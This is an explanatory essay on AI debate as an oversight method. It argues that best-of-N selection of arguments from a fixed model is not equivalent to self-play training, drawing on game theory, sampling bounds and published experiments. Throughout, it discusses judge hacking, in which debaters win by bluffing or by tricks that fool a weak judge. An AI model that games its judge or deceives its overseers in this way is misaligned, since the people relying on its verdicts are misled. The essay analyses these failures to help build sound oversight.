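# Why best-of-N selection is not equivalent to self-play training in AI debate

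## Debate as a training method, and the two ways of making debaters stronger

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker model, and the judge decides which debater gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. The debaters play against each other many times, and learning to win is supposed to make them honest.

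Most experiments since then have left out the training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, noted in 2026 that researchers have mostly asked whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, and have seldom used those verdicts to train anything. In a typical prompted study, researchers instruct an existing language model to argue and record what the judge decides. Such studies are still common. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from language models, all on arguments by a model they had instructed but not trained. Some researchers also have the model write several arguments and show the judge only the most persuasive one. This is best-of-N selection, and it often serves as a substitute for training that takes less compute.

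### The 2018 proposal

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater aims only to raise its own chance of winning.

Debate could let a weak judge assess an answer even when the full case for it is far too big for a person to read. That case is a huge tree of points, objections and replies, and one debate follows one path through it. If both debaters pick their strongest move at every turn, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and his co-authors compared this to the game of Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a move is good but can count the score once two strong players have finished.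 They also showed that, in complexity theory, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation could, with optimal debaters, settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves. They called this complexity result only an analogy, since no real model will play optimally and no human judge is an algorithm.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could be true for some judges and subjects and false for others. If it holds, they hoped that debaters playing as well as possible would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, and that ordinary training would get close to such play and stay there. They also hoped the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

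After training, the model can give its answer without a debate. The value of debate training therefore depends on how it has changed the model.

Their one machine-learning experiment used handwritten digits. An image classifier acted as judge and saw only six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. But these debaters weren't trained either. A search program with full access to the judge tried 10,000 continuations before each move, which made its play nearly optimal. This brute-force method works when a move is one pixel, but it does not carry over to arguments in English. According to Quanta Magazine, the language models of the day were too weak for anyone to try debate in English.

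### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In a debate, one debater (the proposer) offers an answer and the other (the critic) attacks it. Asked how many positive integers below 1,000 are multiples of 3 or 5, a proposer might add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 199 multiples of 5 and answer 532. The critic might reply that this sum counts 15 and the other 65 multiples of 15 twice, so the total should be 466. A judge who could not have solved the problem may still be able to see that 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5.

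Several recent experiments use this form of the game, turning the judge's verdict into a number *r* between 0 and 1. The proposer receives *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked the judge for eight votes on each debate. A proposer that won six of them earned 0.75, and the critic earned 0.25.

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player would do in every position it might meet, so a critic's strategy includes its reply to every solution the proposer could write. The *best response* to an opponent is the strategy that does best against that particular opponent. If a proposer's only mistakes are double counting, a critic that checks only for overlaps is a best response to it, but the same critic would miss another proposer's division errors.

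An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only its own. *Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard, as the amount an opponent could gain by switching to a best response. Suppose a critic wins 30% of its debates against a proposer, and the best possible critic would win 60% against the same proposer. Switching to the best critic would gain 30 percentage points, but you could not discover this by watching the proposer debate the weaker critic, however many debates you watched.

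The judge's weaknesses also affect which strategies win. If the judge tends to believe any critique in bold type, the critic's best response includes bold type. Winning verdicts through the judge's errors, rather than by being right, is called *judge hacking*, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't rule it out. Only the claim about lies and refutations does, and that claim is true only if the judge is good enough.

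The theoretical results about debate concern optimal strategies of this kind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formally defines the first player's payoff as the probability that the judge accepts its claim, and the second player's as one minus that probability. Where a suitable debate protocol exists and the claim is true, the first player has a strategy that keeps its payoff above a fixed level whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds even against opponents whose arguments are far more cunning than anything a prompted model would write. The paper presents the guarantee as the justification for training by self-play.

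*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the corresponding condition, that training must converge to an equilibrium in which both copies of the model try to help the user. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues wrote that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters "have converged in training" on the judge's signal. They used prompted debaters as a proxy in all their experiments, and acknowledged as a limitation that they were really interested in the equilibria that training would produce.

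Nor does anyone know whether training will produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to catch lies because neither is lying, and whichever one starts lying again then wins. They also pointed out that real systems will only play approximately optimally, and that approximately optimal debaters might not be approximately honest. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), says that self-play has done well in Go and other games without any theoretical guarantee.

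### Training a debater and selecting its arguments

Self-play training updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using the results of debates against itself or a model trained alongside it. It usually uses reinforcement learning. For the problem about multiples, the model writes a batch of solutions. The same model, instructed to act as critic, then writes attacks on them, and the judge scores each exchange. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted model debates the next batch, and the process repeats for many steps.

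In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one set of weights played both proposer and critic, every batch contained play from both sides, and the judge stayed fixed. Each side's progress therefore changed the task the other side faced. For example, once the proposer stops double counting, a critic that can only spot overlaps gets no reward, so it has to find real errors of another kind or fool the judge.

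Best-of-N selection does not change the model's weights. The model writes N outputs, a scorer rates them, and the highest-rated one is used. Arcadia Alignment applied this to both players. For each question, the team sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then had the judge score every solution-critique pair. The simulated critic favours the critiques that lower a solution's score most, and the simulated proposer favours the solutions that score best against those critiques. Kenton and colleagues had used a simpler version in 2024 with N = 4, in which the debater model, rather than the judge, chose the most persuasive of its four arguments.

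Best-of-N selection changes which output the judge sees, while self-play training changes the model that produces the outputs. Training also changes the opponent, which is either the same model or one trained alongside it.

Ten tries at the multiples problem might yield seven answers of 532 and three correct answers of 466, and a good selector will show the judge one of the three. But the model will double count just as often when it is next asked about multiples of 4 and 6. A trained model may have dropped the habit altogether, but it may also have picked up something worse, such as a phrase that sways this judge on every question. Arcadia Alignment listed as a limit of its method that selection works on one question at a time, so it cannot show what a model would carry over from one question to the next.

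Training against a *frozen critic* falls between best-of-N selection and self-play training. The proposer learns, but the critic's weights stay fixed, whereas a *co-trained critic* learns along with the proposer. Because a frozen critic doesn't change, the proposer can learn a best response to that one critic and still lose easily to a different one.

Selection is useful to researchers because it works on commercial models whose weights they cannot access, and because it lets them strengthen one debater while keeping the other fixed.

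### What the experiments measure

Studies of debate report several quantities.

- **Win rate** is the share of debates that the judge awards to a given debater.
- **Judge accuracy** is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth.
- **Proposer accuracy** is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, whatever the judge thinks of it.
- **Agreement with ground truth** is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the facts. Kenton and colleagues measured it in 2026 with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

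If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of incorrect and correct ones that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) supplements judge accuracy, which depends heavily on how often the proposer is right. When 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 90% accuracy without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

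These measures can move in opposite directions. The table gives made-up figures for 100 maths problems, before training and after training has gone wrong in each of two possible ways.

| | Before training | Critic learns to bluff | Proposer learns to bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 50 of 60 | 35 of 70 | 50 of 55 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 40 | 5 of 30 | 35 of 45 |
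| Proposer's win rate | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Judge accuracy falls to 60% whether the critic or the proposer is bluffing, but the proposer becomes better at maths in the first case and worse in the second. With a bluffing critic, the judge rejects half the correct solutions, but a correct solution still wins three times as often as a wrong one, so training still rewards the proposer for getting the answer right. Arcadia Alignment made the more general point that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average for proposer accuracy to rise. With a bluffing proposer, a wrong solution wins 78% of the time, so the proposer gains little by solving the problem.

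Under self-play, win rate can stay level either because neither side is learning or because both are learning at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore set proposers and critics saved at different stages of training against one another to see which of the two was still improving.

People who plan to rely on the judge's verdicts need judge accuracy, but proposer accuracy matters more for those who plan to train a model by debate and then ask it for answers directly, as in the 2018 proposal.

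### Assigned and chosen sides

In the original proposal, no debater has to lie. Each picks its own answer, and both may defend the same one. Many experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Irving and colleagues did this in their digits experiment, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty must be the best strategy. The argument is sound, but because it covers any liar, it again requires the best one available, and a model prompted to lie may do so poorly. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to defend one position consistently, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise have ended up arguing for the same position in different words.

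Assigning answers to debaters also limits what a study can measure. Half of the assigned answers are wrong by design, so proposer accuracy is meaningless and the study can report only the judge's performance. The same limit applies when debaters are trained rather than only prompted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debaters trained with assigned sides, so its headline result concerns the judge.

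Wrong answers that a debater chooses differ from those it is assigned. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also studied debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent had to defend the other. On questions about a text that the judge could not see, the first debater chose correctly 88% of the time. The remaining answers were the model's own errors, probably on harder questions than average, whereas an assigned wrong answer may be one that the model can easily tell is wrong. A judge that catches assigned wrong answers may therefore not catch the model's own errors.

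The proposer-and-critic game mixes the two arrangements. The proposer chooses its answer freely, but the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects that answer, even if the answer is right. A critic facing the correct total of 466 can either admit that it is correct and lose, or invent an objection. How often a model invents objections may depend heavily on whether it has been trained to win.

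Most of the evidence on debate comes from models that were not trained to debate, but the argument that debate is safe is about models trained until neither side can do better. Does evidence from prompted or selected debaters make trained debate look safer or less safe than it is?

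## What selection from a fixed model can and cannot produce

No one disputes that if you know how often a model writes each possible argument and how the judge scores each one, you can calculate exactly how often best-of-N selection will show the judge a given argument.

### How much selection can change

Suppose a model has written a pool of K arguments. Rank them from 1, the one the judge likes least, to K, the one it likes most, with no ties. Best-of-N selection draws N arguments at random from the pool, putting each back before the next draw, and keeps the highest-ranked. The winner has rank r or lower only if all N draws do, which happens with probability (r/K)^N. Subtracting the probability that every draw ranks below r leaves

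P(rank r wins) = (r/K)^N − ((r − 1)/K)^N.

Arcadia Alignment used this rule for its simulated proposers and critics. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for any language model with a finite set of outputs.

With 50 arguments and 10 draws, the judge's favourite wins 18% of the time, compared with 2% under plain sampling. One of the top five wins 65% of the time, and the argument ranked 25th wins about once in 3,000 tries.

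Ten draws raised the favourite's probability about ninefold, and they could not have raised it more than tenfold. In general, best-of-N selection multiplies an output's probability by at most N. Writing a for r/K and b for (r − 1)/K, the formula factorises:

a^N − b^N = (a − b)(a^(N−1) + a^(N−2)b + … + b^(N−1)).

Here a − b is the argument's original probability, and the second bracket has N terms, none larger than 1, so selection can make the argument at most N times as likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this limit to bound the harm from a faulty scorer, showing that its error on selected outputs is at most N times its ordinary error. The limit therefore applies to judge hacking as well as to good arguments. If one argument in 10,000 contains a phrase that fools the judge, best-of-16 selection shows the judge that phrase at most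 16 times in 10,000.

Researchers measure the overall change in a model's behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make the better one certain, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The bound is nearly exact when each output is very unlikely, as long arguments usually are.

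Beirami and colleagues also showed that a best-of-N output beats a single fresh output from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because the fresh output has at least a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the best of all N + 1 outputs. The limit is 94% at N = 16 and 98% at N = 50. This win rate only compares the model with itself, and arguments that the model hardly ever writes have almost no effect on it, so a 98% win rate does not show that there is little left to gain.

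Suppose one argument would beat every other, but the model writes it with probability 0.001. The chance that it appears at least once in N draws is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1.6% for 16 draws and 4.9% for 50. A 50% chance takes 693 draws, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. Drawing until the argument appears, rather than fixing N in advance, doesn't solve the problem, since that takes 1,000 draws on average.

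*Coverage* is how much of the set of possible arguments a procedure reaches with a realistic number of samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) quantifies this with a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often a target policy gives its outputs than the base model does, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. The paper bounds how far best-of-N selection can fall short of the target, but only when N exceeds the coefficient multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic term. If the target always makes an argument that the base model makes with probability 0.001, the coefficient is 1,000. The paper also proves that a scorer's mistakes limit the accuracy that best-of-N selection can guarantee, however large N is.

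Selection can also appear to have stopped improving outputs when a larger N would improve them further. Beirami and colleagues constructed a model with 200 outputs, in which the best output had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the second best 1 in 1,000 and the third best 1 in 10. As N grew, the divergence from the original model levelled off, rose again near N = 1,000, levelled off again and rose near N = 100,000. A researcher who increased N from 50 to 200 with this model would usually see no change.

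### What training does with a rare argument

Suppose an idealised training rule multiplies the odds of the argument with initial probability 0.001 by e^0.1, or about 1.105, at every step. The odds start at 1 to 999 and become even when e^(0.1t) = 999, at t ≈ 69 steps. After that, a single draw from the model is more likely than not to produce the argument.

Real reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model has produced. This limit hardly matters for the 0.001 argument. If each training step uses 512 rollouts (complete sampled outputs), the first batch has a 40% chance of containing the argument, and later batches have a higher chance. But if the argument starts at a probability of one in a million, the idealised rule is no longer realistic. Under that rule, the argument needs 138 steps, or 70,656 rollouts. At its starting rate, there is a 93% chance that none of those rollouts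 contains it. Training would then never reward it, so its odds would not rise as the rule assumes. A 50% chance of sampling it at least once would take about 1,350 steps.

Training therefore also needs intermediate behaviors that are rewarded on their own. Suppose a critic can refute a certain kind of false solution by testing it on a small case that breaks it. The critic tests a small case one time in 1,000, and when it does, it picks the case that breaks the solution one time in 1,000, so the full critique appears one time in a million. If testing small cases wins enough debates by itself to earn the same boost per step, the critic does it about half the time after about 69 steps. The full critique then has a probability of about 0.0005, and a batch of 512 contains it 23% of the time, so training can reward it. If testing small cases earns nothing until the critic picks the right one, training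 makes no more progress than selection.

Best-of-N selection has no such intermediate stage, because the model's probabilities are the same before every draw. The two methods can be combined, though. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-N outputs to further fine-tune its language model Llama 2. Fine-tuning on the selected outputs trains the model, so intermediate stages can again serve as stepping stones when researchers draw from the updated version.

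### Training also reweights the base model

It would be wrong to conclude that training creates arguments out of nothing while selection only sorts through what is there. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to the KL divergence times a constant β. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty has an exact formula, which Beirami and colleagues restate:

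trained probability of y ∝ base probability of y × e^(reward of y / β).

At this ideal optimum, training multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so the trained model cannot write an argument that the base model could never write. The idealised rule above follows the same formula, with β shrinking at each step. If the winning argument has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, 69 steps correspond to a β of about 0.145.

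In that simple case, training for 69 steps and selecting from 693 draws lead to the same distribution, which is 2.8 nats from the base model and in which the judge sees the rare argument half the time. In an example with three possible outputs, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N selection and the optimum achieved almost the same win rate at any given divergence. Selection therefore uses divergence efficiently, but reaching a high divergence takes many draws, since each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many on every question.

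Training, by contrast, can spread its computation across questions. The formula treats each question separately, but as Beirami and colleagues point out, in practice developers solve the problem averaged over a set of questions. The same weights must work for all of them. Suppose a pattern of argument wins on every question and starts with a probability of 0.001 on each. Selection takes 6.9 million draws to give the pattern an even chance of appearing on each of 10,000 questions. Training takes 69 steps, which use 35,328 rollouts, and if what the model learns generalizes fully, it will then use the pattern half the time on questions it has never seen.

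The formula also takes the reward as given, whereas in debate a proposer's reward depends on the critic.

### An opponent that adapts

In an example game, the proposer and critic each choose what to write before seeing the other's choice. The proposer can rely on evidence or rhetoric, and the critic has two possible moves. The table shows how often the proposer wins.

| | Critic plays move 1 | Critic plays move 2 |
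|---|---|---|
| Proposer uses evidence | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Proposer uses rhetoric | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Suppose a prompted critic plays move 1 30% of the time. Against it, evidence wins 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68 of debates and rhetoric wins 0.48. Best-of-N selection with a large N will pick evidence, and the researchers will record a win rate of 0.68. If the critic can then adapt, it will play move 1 every time and cut the win rate to 0.4, so the proposer's strategy was already exploitable by 0.28 when it was selected.

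Selection picked evidence only because of how often the critic played each move. If the critic had played move 1 in 70% of debates, rhetoric would have won 72% of its debates and evidence 52%. The researchers would then have reported that debate rewards rhetoric, even though the judge and the game were unchanged.

Suppose instead that each side in turn switches to its best response. The critic answers evidence with move 1, the proposer switches to rhetoric, the critic switches to move 2, and the proposer goes back to evidence. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle between honest and dishonest debaters. The proposer can only escape the cycle by mixing its strategies. If it uses evidence with probability p, its win rate is 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p) against move 1 and 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) against move 2. The two rates are equal at p = 0.6, so a proposer that uses evidence 60% of the time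 and rhetoric 40% wins 60% of its debates whatever the critic does. A critic that plays each move half the time limits any proposer to the same rate.

Selection against a fixed critic does not tend toward this 60/40 mixture. Unless the critic plays exactly 50/50, one of the two strategies is better against it, and a larger N puts more weight on that strategy. A small N leaves some mixture, but its proportions depend on N and on how often the base model plays each strategy.

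Some learning procedures do find such mixtures. In *fictitious play*, each side repeatedly plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past play, and mathematicians have known since 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Dziwoki and Horčík (2025), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, studied a version with random noise in the choices. With a suitable kind of noise, each side's probabilities have the same exponential form as the ideal optimum of KL-penalised training. They proved that this version comes within ε of equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of strategies. For at least an even chance of coming within 0.1 of equilibrium, they calculate that it needs about 5,300 rounds with a million strategies and about 8,900 with a trillion.

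But adding the noise means going through every strategy in every round. Dziwoki and Horčík acknowledge this, and suggest kinds of noise that take less computation for games whose strategies have some internal structure. Nobody can go through every possible argument in English, which the fast result would require, as would the 138-step calculation.

### The game made only of sampled arguments

In the proposer-and-critic form of debate, the critic reads the solution before attacking it, so it can choose the worst reply to each one. If J(a, c) is the judge's probability of accepting answer a after reading critique c, a perfect critic brings each answer down to its lowest J, and a perfect proposer chooses the answer whose lowest J is highest. The value of the full game is

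V = max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ].

Arcadia Alignment's *nested selection*, which selects critiques and then solutions, follows this structure. It addresses part of the adaptation problem because the critic's choice now depends on the proposer's. But both choices are limited to what the model has written, so the result is the solution to the *sampled game*, the smaller game containing only the arguments that were sampled.

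Leaving out answers can only lower the calculated value, because the maximum is taken over fewer options, while leaving out critiques can only raise it, because the minimum is taken over fewer. *Hide-and-Seek with Directional Sensing* (Borri, Bopardikar et al., 2011) proves a corresponding result for a player hiding treasure from a searcher, whose calculated security level changes in only one direction as the player considers more of the searcher's strategies. A debate experiment leaves out both answers and critiques, so its calculated value can be too high or too low.

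The following made-up scores show how.

| | Against a routine critique | Against the decisive critique | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bluff for a wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unanswerable trick for a wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose first that the trick does not exist. In the full game, the critic refutes the bluff with the decisive critique, so the proposer does best by giving the correct solution. But if that critique is too rare to appear among the critic's samples, the bluff wins 90% of the time in the sampled game, and selection picks it. Debate then looks unsafe, even though a critic that had learned the decisive critique would have made it safe.

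Now suppose the trick does exist, the proposer writes it once in a million attempts, and the sample contains the decisive critique. Selection rejects the bluff and picks the correct solution, which wins 70% of the time. Debate looks safe, but a proposer that had learned the trick would win 95% of the time with a wrong answer.

If both the trick and the decisive critique are missing from the samples, the sampled game has a value of 0.9 and the full game 0.95. Although these values are close, the researchers would wrongly conclude that the danger was a bluff that better critiques could defeat, rather than a trick that no critique could defeat.

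Even when the pool contains a decisive critique, the critic may use it too rarely to make a bluff lose. Suppose the pool has one decisive critique and 49 routine ones. A best-of-10 critic uses the decisive one only 18% of the time, so the bluff's average score is 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.75, which still beats the correct solution's 0.7. With a best-of-15 critic, the bluff's average falls to 0.69 and it loses.

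Arcadia Alignment published a case in which the outcome depended on a single critique. A wrong program calculated the average length of a random walk on a star-shaped network, using a formula that the proposer had guessed from one example. One critic tried a network with two arms of length 1, calculated an answer of 6, and said that the formula matched. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique tried the same network, got 4, and pointed out the mismatch, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the formula does fail on that network and the judge was right to reject the program, but the critique that persuaded it contained an arithmetic error. Selection kept that critique because it lowered the judge's score, which is the only thing selection can measure. On another programming problem, even the strongest critique in the sample contained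 no working counterexample.

### What a sample can guarantee

*Randomized Sampling for Large Zero-Sum Games* (Bopardikar, Borri and colleagues, 2013) studies a player who cannot examine the whole game and instead solves a random piece of it. The resulting strategy is generally not secure in the whole game, but with high probability it is secure against an opponent who also chooses from a random sample.

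The simplest case is a check on an answer that the proposer has already chosen. Suppose we draw 19 fresh critiques and record the lowest score the answer receives. If the opponent then draws one more critique from the same model, the chance that it lowers the score below that record is at most 1 in 20, because each of the 20 critiques is equally likely to be the most damaging. If the opponent instead draws 50 critiques and uses the best, we need 950 initial draws to keep the same 1 in 20 limit. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the full game, which makes the method attractive for games as large as debate.

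The guarantee assumes an opponent who samples from the same distribution as the player, however, and a trained critic does not. Bopardikar and colleagues also found that when the distributions differ, the number of samples needed to find a secure strategy grows by roughly a factor μ, which measures how much more likely the damaging moves are under the opponent's distribution than under the player's. If training raises the probability of a decisive critique from 0.001 to 0.5, μ can be as high as 500. If the fixed model would never write the critique, no finite number of samples is enough. The one exception is that a player can safely ignore a move if it knows of another that is at least as damaging in every situation.

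### Adding best responses until nothing improves

Game theorists have a standard way to get from a small sample of strategies to the full game. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the *double oracle* algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary decides where to place cameras. An oracle here is any method for finding a best response. The algorithm starts with a restricted game containing one or a few strategies for each side, and repeats three steps:

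1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game.
2. For each side, search the full game for a best response to the other side's equilibrium strategy.
3. Add these best responses to the restricted game.

In the evidence-and-rhetoric game, suppose the proposer starts with only evidence and the critic with only move 2. The proposer wins 0.8. The critic then searches the full game and finds move 1, which cuts this to 0.4. The value of the full game must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, because the proposer can do no better than 0.8 against move 2 and the critic can do no better than 0.4 against evidence. The current solution could therefore be off by up to 0.4. Once move 1 is added, the critic always plays it, and the proposer searches and finds rhetoric. With rhetoric added too, the proposer mixes 60/40 and the critic 50/50 at equilibrium. Neither side can improve on 0.6, so the algorithm stops.

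McMahan and colleagues proved that the algorithm always ends at an equilibrium of the full game if the number of strategies is finite. It often needs only a small part of the game. On one map with 92 possible camera placements, it finished in 30 rounds and 18 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took almost two and a half hours.

Nested selection carries out step 1 and omits step 2. It finds the best answer and the most damaging critiques among those it has, but it doesn't then search for a new critique aimed at the winning answer, or for a new answer that would survive all the critiques. Drawing 50 more of each enlarges the restricted game, but the new draws come from the same distribution as the old ones, regardless of the current solution.

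Step 2 is hard when strategies are as complex as ways of arguing. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaces the exact search with training, in a method called *policy-space response oracles*. Every strategy is a neural network. The algorithm holds a mixture of the opponent's networks fixed, trains a new network against it by reinforcement learning, adds the new network to the collection, and estimates by simulation how well each network does against each of the others. Applied to debate, the method would keep a growing set of proposers and critics. Each new critic would train against a mixture of all the proposers so far, including old ones whose tricks are no longer used.

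Ordinary self-play searches for better responses but usually doesn't keep a collection of strategies to train against. In their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) contrast ordinary self-play, where a strategy trains directly against itself, with training against a varied population, which can make the resulting strategy more robust. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents learning alongside each other can overfit to one another and then do badly against unfamiliar partners or opponents.

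In theory, any method that works by adding best responses may also need many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the double oracle algorithm has to add all three strategies before it can stop. Dziwoki and Horčík describe a worse case, in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. If both start at 1 and the search always returns the smallest number that beats the opponent, the algorithm adds every number in turn. They also cite a proof that, in the worst case, any method relying only on best responses needs a number of rounds close to the square root of the number of strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved that the double oracle algorithm can take exponentially many rounds in games where players move in sequence, as debaters do, though their proof for this class of games assumes that ties between equally good responses are broken in the worst possible way.

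Bighashdel and colleagues give a more encouraging condition for policy-space response oracles. In a finite game, the version that trains against equilibrium mixtures will eventually reach an equilibrium if each search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. Repeated sampling from a fixed language model could also meet this condition, because the model gives almost any text a probability above zero. But the condition doesn't limit how long this takes, and an argument with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of appearing at least once.

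Researchers who measure a trained debater's exploitability face the same problem, since in a large game they can only test the best response they manage to find. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that this gives a lower bound on the true exploitability. They use the term *resource-bounded* equilibrium when a search with given resources finds no improvement for either side. A critic trained for longer, or from a better starting model, might still find a way to win.

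## The view that selection is a good enough stand-in for training

Researchers who use selection in place of training accept that a fixed model will almost never write some arguments. They claim only that selection pushes debaters in the same direction as training would, and far enough to show whether a set of debate rules is promising. Dan Valentine, a co-author of a 2024 study of best-of-16 debaters, wrote in an online discussion that selection with the judge's preferences as the score is a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL [reinforcement learning] training". He expected actual training to apply a lot more pressure.

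Arcadia Alignment defended this view more fully in 2026. If a training run fails, the cause may be the learning rate or some other setting, so researchers cannot easily tell whether the debate rules would have worked. Selection has few such settings. It also works on the strongest commercial models, and researchers can decide after sampling how much selection pressure to put on each player. The team called success under selection necessary but not sufficient for success in training. On this view, if picking the solutions that survive debate doesn't make a proposer more accurate, rewarding the same solutions in training won't either.

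Whether debate works under best-of-N selection is a sensible rule of thumb for deciding which training runs to pay for. Training starts from the same model and the same judge, so its first updates favour roughly the outputs that selection would pick. But success under selection isn't strictly necessary for success under training, because a bluff that wins under selection may lose to a trained critic.

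One objection is that best-of-N selection is too weak to stand in for training, because it uses about as many samples as a single step of reinforcement learning, and models are trained for many steps. Arcadia Alignment's team replied that one step changes the weights very little, whereas selection returns the favoured outputs themselves. They pointed out that the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points as N grew. In some settings, best-of-10 selection also lowered proposer accuracy while raising the win rate, so it was strong enough to produce judge hacking.

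Both observations concern arguments that the model writes fairly often. A trick that appears in one sample in 1,000 will appear in at most 1% of the arguments that best-of-10 selection picks.

### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Early support for using selection in place of training came from a reading task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a science-fiction story and a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each debater argued for its assigned answer over three rounds before a judge who could not see the story. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story.

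The debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 arguments at each turn. A preference model, also GPT-4-Turbo but without access to the story, chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. To score an argument before the opponent had replied, the researchers put a placeholder in the opponent's turn. The selected argument was therefore a good reply to the placeholder, but not necessarily to the actual opponent.

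| Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges were much more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, where a single model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The researchers also built 20 debaters from four language models, using different amounts of selection and revision, and rated them in a tournament using Elo, the rating system from chess. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, which matters more for training than the advantage over consultancy. Being persuasive helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the wrong one, and the pattern also held for judges whose preferences had not guided the selection.

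By contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggested that this happened because developers had already tuned the models to be honest. The models would then argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, leaving selection more room to improve the dishonest consultants.

If selection is a fair stand-in for training, these results suggest that training debaters to win will make judges more accurate, while training a lone persuader will make them less accurate. Khan and colleagues drew the first conclusion, though they called their evidence about optimal play weak.

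The choice of language model affected a debater's rating most, so much of the trend across the 20 debaters reflects general ability. A narrower comparison of best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 showed the same relationship. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings stopped rising beyond N = 16, but the researchers had also raised the sampling temperature for N = 32, and they suspected that the added randomness had made the arguments too varied. The plateau therefore doesn't show how debate would behave under more optimization pressure.

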